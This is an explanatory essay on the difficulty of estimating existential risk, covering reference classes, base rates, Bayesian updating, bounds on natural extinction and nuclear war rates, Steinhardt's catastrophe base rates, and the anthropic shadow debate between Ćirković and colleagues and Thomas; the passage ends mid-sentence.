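# Why existential risk is hard to study: no past cases, weak incentives and biased judgement

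## What an existential risk is and how ordinary risks are studied

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers usually divide these risks into natural ones, such as a large asteroid impact, and anthropogenic (human-caused) ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. If such an extinction or loss happened, it would be an existential catastrophe. None has happened, so researchers lack the set of past cases that most research on danger starts from.

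The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, and it can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, and it can be endurable, meaning that people can recover or cope, or terminal, meaning that they die or their prospects are permanently crippled. These combine into six categories, and Bostrom gave an example for each of the first five.

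| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The last cell holds any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later definitions tend to refer to humanity's potential, which means nearly the same thing. The definition doesn't depend on probability, so a danger can be existential and also extremely unlikely.

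Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term than existential risk. It means a risk of serious harm across the world, from which humanity might still recover, and there is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts. Humanity could not recover from extinction, but European society did recover from the Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people and a tenth of everyone then alive. Some writers call the Black Death a regional catastrophe because most of the world escaped it.

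Existential risks differ from endurable ones in the permanence of the harm, however much suffering is involved. Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable, though it would be horrible. He did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an existential risk, but he did count the all-out war that the United States and the Soviet Union might have fought.

Two outcomes short of extinction also count as existential catastrophes. One is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover, perhaps because, as Bostrom suggested, their ancestors had already used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores. The other is permanent tyranny, in which a world government with enough surveillance to defeat every revolt could hold humanity to a small part of what it might have achieved. These outcomes pose a problem for research that extinction does not. Whether a collapse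 is existential depends on what happens over the following thousands of years, so the people living through it could not know whether it was.

### How an insurer studies car accidents

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by two critics of such forecasts, uses car insurance to illustrate how ordinary risks are estimated. An insurer begins with a reference class, the set of past cases it treats as comparable to the one in hand. For a new customer, this might be every driver in the same city. The insurer then counts how many of those drivers had accidents. Suppose 4,000 of the city's 100,000 drivers had one last year. The base rate, which is how often the event occurred among the comparable cases, is 4 per cent. If the insurer also knows that the customer is under 25, it can narrow the class to drivers of that age. If 500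 of the 5,000 drivers under 25 had accidents, the base rate for that class is 10 per cent.

The city then acts on the number by lowering its speed limits, and the insurer counts accidents again a year later. If they have fallen from 4,000 to 3,000, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it typically moves a count of that size by about 63 (the square root of 4,000). Better weather might explain the fall, and a comparison with a similar city that kept its old limits would help to check this. The recount also reveals errors in the earlier steps. An insurer that chose a bad reference class sets the wrong premiums and discovers the mistake when it loses money.

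No reference class is uniquely correct, even for drivers. AI as Normal Technology suggests that estimates of accident risk might differ by about 20 per cent between datasets, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gave the example of a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent but looked likely to some people in 2015. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate.

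Estimating a risk by counting past cases doesn't work for existential risk, because there are no past cases. Researchers have to use other kinds of events instead. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. AI as Normal Technology rejects all of these, arguing that none is evidence about whether anyone could build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

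Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, was more willing to use such comparisons, and asked what starting probability they imply for human extinction by 2070 through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The answer ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes were used and how they were combined. Freitas Groff took this as a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. That seems fair, since even the low end is not negligible for an event of this size. But the range spans a factor of more than a thousand, while the car insurer had to accept a difference of only a fifth. An estimate that depends so heavily on the analyst's choice of comparison cannot be used the way insurers use a base rate.

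Counting again after an intervention does not work for existential risks either. If governments spend heavily on prevention for ten years and no catastrophe follows, the count is still zero, as it was before they started. A programme that halved the danger would leave the same record as one that achieved nothing, and there is no second, unprotected Earth to compare with. Asteroids are a partial exception, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Bostrom wrote that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent at all.

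When researchers can't count past cases, they can often run experiments instead, as carmakers do when they crash cars on purpose. But the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) pointed out in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that the long-term consequences of nuclear war are "not a problem amenable to experimental verification—at least not more than once".

Smaller trials cannot always substitute for past cases. The United States and the Soviet Union exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before a 1963 treaty ended such tests, and no one detected an effect on the climate. Sagan explained why this did not show that a nuclear war would leave the climate unharmed. The test explosions were spread over many years and took place above desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. He and his colleagues expected much of the cooling after a war to come from the smoke of burning cities.

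### Probability when there is nothing to count

A statement such as "the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent" therefore expresses a credence rather than a frequency. A credence is a probability understood as a degree of belief, given the available evidence. An objective chance is a feature of the world and does not depend on what anyone believes. Bostrom used the first atomic bomb to show how much the two can differ.

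During the American wartime project to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might become hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse, the heat would make nearby nuclei fuse, and the reaction would spread around the planet. Teller took this worry to Hans Bethe and others, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts.

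Several of the physicists found persuasive reasons why this could not happen, and in 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument. Their summary, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, states that the heated air always loses more energy to radiation than it gains from the reactions. But on the last page, as the nuclear history blog Restricted Data points out, they left open a "distant possibility" that some other kind of burning could sustain itself, and called for more work. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a proof that neither the air nor the oceans can ignite in this way under any circumstances.

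Physics did not change between 1945 and 1979, so the objective chance was zero all along. Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk, and as the first of human making, because the people who had to decide could not be certain of that. They could act only on what they knew. Teller wrote something similar to his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945. In his opinion the danger had been greater at the first test than it would be with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, since the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. As a claim about explosions this would be odd. It makes sense as a claim about credence. (Restricted Data suspects that Teller was also playing up the old doubts to make his new confidence look firmer.)

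One way to measure a person's credence in an event is to ask what odds they would accept in a bet on it. Bostrom noted that this fails for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

There is still a rule for changing a credence when new evidence arrives. Write $H$ for a hypothesis, $\neg H$ for its being false, and $E$ for the evidence. Bayes' theorem is then:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

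$P(H)$ is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before observing the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the credence afterwards. $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence if the hypothesis is true.

In the insurer example, suppose that 10 per cent of drivers are reckless. A reckless driver has a 30 per cent chance of an accident in any year, and everyone else has a 5 per cent chance. A new customer has an accident in the first year. The top of the fraction is the probability that a driver is reckless and has an accident, which is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The bottom is the probability that any driver has an accident, so we add 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for drivers who aren't reckless and get 0.075. The insurer's credence that the customer is reckless should rise from 10 per cent to 0.03 / 0.075, which is 40 per cent.

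If the customer had instead had no accident that year, the same calculation would give 0.07 / 0.925, or about 7.6 per cent. An accident multiplies the credence by four, while a year without one changes it little, because an accident-free year is not much less probable for a reckless driver than for a careful one.

Every input to that calculation came from counting. The prior was a base rate, and the likelihoods were the accident frequencies of two groups of drivers. Bayes' theorem is equally valid for existential risk, but there people have to estimate the prior, and often the likelihoods, by judgement. Every year on record has passed without an existential catastrophe.

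### Why ordinary risk management does not carry over

The trouble extends beyond estimation. Bostrom argued that existential risks have a cluster of features which make the ordinary ways of managing risk ineffective:

- Trial and error is unavailable. With most hazards people see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody in a position to use the lesson, so people have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before any harm has proved the need.
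- Humans have no evolved or cultural methods for coping. Their intuitions and institutions grew out of long experience with dangerous animals, poisonous food, epidemics, earthquakes and wars, which came often enough for people to adapt. Nobody has witnessed an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom thought that collective fear was probably out of proportion to the danger for that simple reason.
- Protection is a global public good, meaning that no one can keep others from enjoying it and one person's safety uses up none of anyone else's. Markets may therefore supply too little of it.
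- Future generations have a stake. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm, by a factor that depends on how steeply one discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a harm a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same harm today.

These points are of different kinds. It follows more or less from the definition that no one can learn from an existential catastrophe by going through it. The claim about fear is psychological, and Bostrom offered little evidence for it. He described the study of risk perception as active but "rather messy", and warned that even firm findings about how people judge their personal risks might not transfer to existential ones. How much weight to give future generations is an ethical question, and someone who gives them none would reject that point but keep the other three, since extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

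The remaining problems are evidence, incentives and judgement. Researchers have no past cases to count. Those who could pay for protection would receive only a small share of the benefit, because most of it would go to people in other countries and people not yet born. Human judgement developed among smaller, more frequent dangers, so it may be a poor guide to existential risk. The lack of past cases comes first, because without some estimate of the danger, nobody can say how far spending and fear fall short of what it warrants.

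## What can be learned from a record without a single case

A long enough run of years without an existential catastrophe rules out a high annual risk. If humanity had faced a 50 per cent risk of extinction every year, its chance of surviving the last twenty years would have been about one in a million. A longer record can rule out lower levels of annual risk.

Suppose that a danger has the same chance $m$ of striking in every year. The chance of getting through one year is $1-m$, and the chance of getting through $T$ years is $(1-m)^T$. When $m$ is small, this is very nearly

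$$P(\text{no event in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-mT}$$

If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of a century without one is 37 per cent. That chance depends only on the annual rate multiplied by the number of years, so testing a rate ten times lower requires a record ten times longer.

### A ceiling and an estimate

Statisticians use this formula to find the rates that would make an empty record surprising. Setting $e^{-mn}$ equal to 0.05 gives $mn \approx 3$, so any rate above $3/n$ would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing an event in $n$ trials. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper for drug-safety professionals, explains that drug companies use the rule when a feared side effect doesn't appear in their trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has the reaction,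 the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 1 in 500. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, so treating the bound as an estimate makes unobserved reactions look more common than they are.

For an estimate, people often turn to the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. Laplace assumed that before any observation every value of the unknown probability $p$, from 0 to 1, is equally credible. Bayes' theorem then weights each value by $(1-p)^n$, its likelihood after $n$ trials without an event. The average of $p$ under those weights is the probability of an event on the next trial:

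$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

Laplace illustrated his rule of succession with the sunrise. After five thousand years of sunrises, the rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. The rule suits someone who knows only that an event can happen and can fail to happen. People usually know more than that about the dangers they face, and the rule leaves out that knowledge.

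### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. The rule of three therefore caps the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 67,000 a year, and Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1 in 200,002. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the fullest treatment of this record. It uses survival time, which covers every natural hazard, including any that nobody has discovered. Adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would be less reliable because each of those risks is uncertain and the list may be incomplete.

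Their model is the formula above with a constant extinction rate, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. For each possible rate, they calculated the probability of surviving as long as humans have and compared it with the probability at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, which would make 200,000 years of survival almost certain. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving this long is a tenth as probable as at the baseline, and they rejected higher rates with modest confidence. At 1 in 14,000, it is a millionth as probable, and they regarded anything higher as almost impossible.

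The bounds also depend on when the record begins. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Fossils from Morocco are about 315,000 years old, though the skull may be more primitive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried starting the record at the split from the Neanderthals and at the origin of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
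|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the loosest of these bounds, 1 in 14,000 a year, comes to only 0.7 per cent over a century. The tightest is less trustworthy because it relies on the survival of the whole genus, which is weaker evidence of the risk to any one species. *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* both died out while the genus survived.

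Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their bounds against other species. The highest mammal estimate they collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for a single species. That is well below both bounds from the 200,000-year record, though above the 1 in 870,000 for the genus. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, so surviving 200,000 years is not unusual for a human species. Geologists count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

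Volcanic eruptions were the hardest check to reconcile with the bound of 1 in 87,000. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years, so the bound could not be right if each one caused human extinction. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues wrote that this rate exceeds even their 1 in 14,000 bound, but this appears to be a slip, since 1 in 17,000 is slightly lower.) But archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years. Eruptions large enough to accompany mass extinctions occur only every 20 to 30 million years.

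These comparisons matter because only a surviving species can look up its own record, which might make the record misleading. Evidence from the fate of other mammals is less likely to mislead in this way.

The bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites the researcher Seth Baum's caution that the calculation ignores how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues noted that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. They argued that the old record still constrains such claims. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year must also believe that modern conditions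 have made the natural risk at least 14 times as high, or at least 870 times as high on the tightest bound.

### Eighty-one years of nuclear weapons

Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 (National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2023). That makes 81 years without a nuclear war. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7 per cent, on the annual probability of one. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century is about 98 per cent. The lower bound is zero, so the record rules out almost none of the possible probabilities for the next century.

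The record does exclude very high rates. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 5,000, and the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman called 10 per cent "almost surely too high". Lower rates are much harder to tell apart. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent a year and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record only about doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate. Yet over a century the higher rate means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10 per cent. For the rule of three to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent a year, the world would have to avoid nuclear war until about 4945.

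Even the count of zero depends on how nuclear war is defined. Hellman likened each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and counted sixty-six tails in a row. His definition covers only wars in which more than one side had nuclear weapons, so it excludes the bombing of Japan. If the count starts with the first Soviet test in 1949, the record is 77 years long and the bound rises to 3.9 per cent.

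Laplace's rule gives a 1/83, or 1.2 per cent, chance of nuclear war in the next year. If that chance stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 70 per cent. But each further year without nuclear war would lower the estimate, which reduces the figure for the century to 55 per cent. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines the historical record with expert opinion and forecasters' predictions, and estimates the chance of such an exchange at 0.38 per cent a year. For nuclear war of any kind, Rethink Priorities estimated about 1.1 per cent a year. This is close to Laplace's figure, but the agreement is weak support for either estimate because both draw on the same decades without nuclear war.

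All these figures concern nuclear war, which might leave many survivors. Estimating the risk of extinction also requires the chance that a war would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took President Kennedy's reported odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, "between one out of three and even", and assumed that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. The risk for that year would then be at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. They concluded that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but acknowledged that this relies far more on speculation. Both inputs are guesses, and 1962 was not a typical year. Their contrast between the two records is better supported, since 200,000 years of human survival make a high natural risk very hard to believe, while 81 years with nuclear weapons are too few to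 rule out a high nuclear risk.

### Changing dangers and new ones

A constant rate is a reasonable model for asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have also become more numerous and widespread since their early history, so their ancestors' record probably overstates the natural danger today. Nuclear danger, by contrast, has changed within a single lifetime. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, the world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. The Soviet Union has collapsed, more states have acquired nuclear weapons, and the National Academies list hypersonic missiles, cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence among the new complications.

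When the rate changes from year to year, $mT$ in the formula becomes the sum of all the yearly rates:

$$P(\text{no event in } T \text{ years}) = e^{-\int_0^T m(s)\,ds}$$

When the risk changes over time, the record limits only its average over the period. A steady risk of nuclear war of 10 per cent a year is almost incompatible with the record. But if the risk was 0.1 per cent a year for 71 years and 10 per cent a year for the last ten, the chance of no war in all that time would be about one in three. An upper bound on the past average is therefore an upper bound on the present risk only if the risk has not grown.

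A technology that doesn't yet exist has no years of exposure at all. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that existing life uses. The biologists feared that predators could not eat these bacteria and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would miss them. For mirror bacteria, $T = 0$, so the formula gives an empty record a probability of 1 whatever $m$ is, and every rate fits equally well. Laplace's rule gives one half, which is just its starting assumption. Similarly, the 200,000 years of human history before 1945 gave no evidence about how likely nuclear war would be once nuclear weapons existed.

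### One risk and two reference classes

When the record is short, researchers can borrow cases from a wider reference class. They then have to choose among classes with different base rates, as with a possible Greek exit from the euro. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

One way to estimate the risk that humans die out within a century is to use the extinction rate for all vertebrate species under the conditions of the last two million years, since humans are vertebrates. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation and the sixth mass extinction* uses a background rate for that period of 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century. At that rate, the risk to humans would be 1 in 5,000.

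Humans also live in the industrial age, so they can also be compared with vertebrate species since 1900. The same paper evaluates 29,400 species and puts the number lost at about 543. Over roughly 120 years, that is about 1.5 per cent a century, or 1 in 65, which is nearly 80 times the previous estimate.

Either class can be defended, but both have drawbacks. The older class leaves out everything that industry has changed. The modern one includes many species whose habitats humans destroyed, and humans are much less vulnerable to that than a frog species confined to one valley. An analyst might narrow the class to species with large populations, wide ranges and varied diets, which, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, all tend to protect against extinction. But humans also have large bodies and long generations, which sometimes go with higher risk. The usual advice is to use the narrowest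 class that still has enough cases, but narrowing it to species with a global technological civilisation leaves only humans, and so no past extinctions to count.

Averaging across classes shifts the difficulty to choosing the kind of average. Freitas Groff collected comparisons to estimate the share of existing species that a newly superintelligent species would drive extinct. They included the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived and the island birds that died out because of invasive mammals. The estimates ranged from 0 to 67 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6.69 per cent, almost thirteen times the weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to small values and was 0.524 per cent.

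### Steinhardt's case for broader classes

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argues that we can still get usable numbers from history by counting catastrophes well short of extinction. He makes this case in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the essay he published as *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. He thinks stories about the future mislead people because they are too specific to be probable, and he points out that most competitive forecasters start from reference classes instead.

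Steinhardt drew on Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Seventeen events killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, and all were wars, famines or epidemics. Eleven of them have happened since 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2 per cent a year. Events ten times as deadly were roughly a tenth as frequent. He therefore put the rate for catastrophes that kill 10 per cent of humanity at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years.

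The second figure rests on less evidence than the first. Only two events on Steinhardt's list killed more than a tenth of humanity, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1 per cent a year, half the rate he got from the pattern. There have been none since 1500, so the rule of three shows only that the rate for that period is below about 0.6 per cent a year. The death tolls are also rough. Steinhardt estimates that the Black Death killed 27 per cent of the world's people, whereas in other accounts it killed a tenth. He acknowledges that many historical numbers are guesswork and that older disasters are probably missing, since even famines seem to become more common in recent centuries.

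Even so, 2 per cent a year is an ordinary base rate. No one doubts that the next pandemic or great war will belong to the same class as past ones, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three can still be useful to a planner.

The risk from new technologies is harder to judge from past cases. Steinhardt accepts that none of the many new technologies in history has itself caused a catastrophe on this scale, so newness alone is weak evidence of danger. He looks for technologies that share features with past causes of catastrophe. Epidemics and invasive species copy themselves and attack victims that have not adapted to them, while armies and hunters coordinate. An engineered pathogen would copy itself, and artificial intelligence might both copy itself and coordinate.

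His evidence for taking such features seriously includes the extinctions between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when about 34 per cent of mammal species died out, compared with an expected 4 per cent. Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost about 5 per cent of its larger mammal species, while Australasia lost about two thirds.

The objection is that the choice of reference class settles the point in dispute. Anyone who compares AI to an invasive predator has already accepted that it would compete with humans and that they could not adapt in time, while anyone who compares it to electricity has accepted that it would remain a tool. Both can count their cases correctly and still not persuade each other, because they disagree about which cases to count. AI as Normal Technology makes much the same objection to every class proposed for AI.

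Steinhardt's approach partly makes up for the lack of past cases. It replaces an argument about how large the risk is with narrower questions that people can investigate, such as whether a system can copy itself and whether anyone could stop it. They still have to decide how much each answer should add to their estimate of the risk.

Whether to measure exposure to risk in years or in economic growth is open to dispute. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If danger keeps pace with economic growth, the period since 1900 counts for as much exposure as the nineteen centuries before it, and catastrophes should now be much more frequent. He doesn't see that in his data, which show a calm since about 1960, but he would like someone to analyse the question properly.

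A curve fitted to historical data gives a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to that, an estimate based on his own judgement.

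## Whether our own survival biases the record

Humanity's two hundred thousand years of survival are evidence against a high natural risk of extinction, unless survivors' records are misleading. Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that killed all their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, which limits the evidence because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), named after these unobservable catastrophes, argues that they lead people to underestimate the most lethal dangers. If so, the natural risk could be well above the bounds that people have drawn from humanity's long survival.

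### The supervolcano argument

The simplest model in *Anthropic Shadow* covers one period of a million years and one hazard, a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba. An eruption occurs with probability $P$, and if it does, humans survive it with probability $Q$. The people alive at the end have one of two histories behind them. Either there was no eruption, which has probability $1-P$, or there was one and their ancestors lived through it, which has probability $PQ$. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is therefore

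$$P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Ćirković and colleagues took $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, which gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. On 200 such planets, we would expect eruptions on 100, and humans would die out on 90 of those. That leaves 110 planets with survivors, only ten of which had an eruption. Survivors who take that frequency as the chance of an eruption will put it at 1 in 11 when it is 1 in 2, so their estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5.

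The error is larger for more lethal hazards. For rare events it approaches a factor of $1/Q$, which grows without limit as $Q$ falls towards zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

By the same formula, the error is small for dangers that people would probably survive. If $Q$ is 0.9, the true rate is at most 11 per cent above the estimate. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the error would be about 0.1 per cent. So even if the argument is sound, it gives little reason to discount the 81 years without a nuclear war, unless such a war would have killed nearly everyone.

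Ćirković and colleagues thought the shadow might affect estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares. As a possible illustration, they plotted Earth's known impact craters by size and age. Large young craters are missing from the plot, and the only clear outlier is the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater. But large impacts are rare, so one would expect few in any short period even if they were harmless.

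### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas extends the model to a long series of generations, with a chance $P$ of an eruption before each one. Jack, a member of the latest generation, knows $Q$ and wants to estimate $P$. He can count the past eruptions in the geological record, none of which was fatal.

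Thomas argues that Jack has to take account of two effects. Life's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because frequent ones would probably have ended life before Jack was born. But given that life survived, the observed frequency of eruptions suggests a higher true rate, which is the shadow argument's conclusion. The two effects cancel, so Jack should believe that the true rate is close to the frequency he observed.

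A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Jack's record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and $Q$ is 0.1. Jack is comparing the hypotheses that $P$ is 1/2 and that $P$ is 1/11. The chance of surviving one period is $1-P+PQ$, which is 0.55 on the first hypothesis and about 0.92 on the second. The first row of the table gives the chance of surviving all eleven.

| Evidence | Probability if $P$ = 1/2 | Probability if $P$ = 1/11 | Which hypothesis it favours |
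|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the second row, where the single eruption favours the higher rate, but the first row favours the lower rate far more strongly. Someone who flipped a coin of unknown bias eleven times and saw one head would also get final odds of 72 to 1, even though their survival didn't depend on the flips.

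This holds for any numbers. In $n$ periods, the probability of $k$ eruptions that are all survivable is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k$$

The part before the multiplication sign is the formula for $k$ heads in $n$ coin flips. The factor $Q^k$ does not depend on $P$, so it cancels out of Bayes' theorem when Jack compares values of $P$. Once he knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none was fatal.

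The mistake is to reverse a conditional probability. If Jack learned from some other source that $P$ was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods, because his ancestors' survival suggests that they were lucky. But if he learns that eruptions occurred in 1/11 of past periods, he has no reason to think his ancestors were lucky. For people who already know that there was no fatal eruption, a frequency of 1/11 supports $P = 1/2$ more strongly than any other value. But survival has already given them strong reason to think that $P$ is close to zero.

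Thomas describes this as base-rate neglect and illustrates it with a medical test. If a test misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases of a disease, a negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certain to have the disease before the test may still be more likely than not to have it. A longer record doesn't help the shadow argument either. If Jack had ten times as many periods with the same frequency of eruptions, each of the odds in the table would be raised to the tenth power, which would favour the lower rate even more strongly.

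Ćirković and colleagues also gave a general version of their model, with several possible disasters and an unknown chance that each is lethal. Its formula for the probability of surviving and observing a given number of disasters has the same structure as the one above. If all rates are equally credible at the start, as they assumed, the average estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession with no correction for survival. So their own mathematics supports Thomas's answer when they use all of the evidence.

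Thomas's claim requires a long record, and even then the observed frequency can be too low. If every eruption is fatal, so that $Q = 0$, Jack will certainly find none in his past, but the true rate can't be below zero and is probably a little above it. The same is true of the chance of heads for someone who flips a coin 1,000 times and gets only tails. Any record with no events can underestimate the rate in this way, and Jack's survival doesn't add to the problem.

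### A net, a dog and a Martian

The shadow argument is appealing partly because selection effects often do ruin evidence. Thomas considers someone who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing about smaller fish from her catch, since she could not have caught any. In the same way, it seems, Jack can learn nothing about fatal eruptions from his record.

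Now suppose the woman knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught any with this net. Jack's survival is like the large holes in this second case, because whether he exists depends on how dangerous the volcanoes are.

A similar contrast applies to studies of survivors. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is little evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found centenarians even if it were unhealthy. It would be much stronger evidence if the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100.

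Thomas changes the coin example one step at a time to find out which kind of case Jack is in. First, the person flipping the coin has a dog that barks at each head with probability $1-Q$. The dog stays silent through all the flips. Its silence is evidence that there were few heads, but the person has already counted the heads and can ignore the dog. The mathematics is identical to the volcano model, where heads correspond to eruptions and barks to fatal eruptions.

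Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill learns everything that Jack knows about eruptions on Earth. She would have existed even if one of them had ended life there, so her own survival doesn't bias her evidence. She can reason as the coin flipper does and conclude that the rate is close to the observed frequency.

Jack and Jill both know that they both exist. The only relevant difference in their knowledge is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas argues that, given what they both know, each of them should consider the two identities equally probable whatever the eruption rate is. Learning which one he is therefore gives Jack no evidence about the eruption rate, so he can trust the record if Jill can.

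Thomas argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. On this view, it makes no difference that Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack could not. Jack also did not know in advance that Earth had been spared, since he could not rule out by pure reasoning that he had been born on Mars.

Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) had already made the central point with another example. Crisford imagined a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate suggests. But a blue sky is also evidence of a low rate, and again the two effects cancel. Crisford then asked whether anything changes when the catastrophe would kill the observers instead of changing the sky's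 colour.

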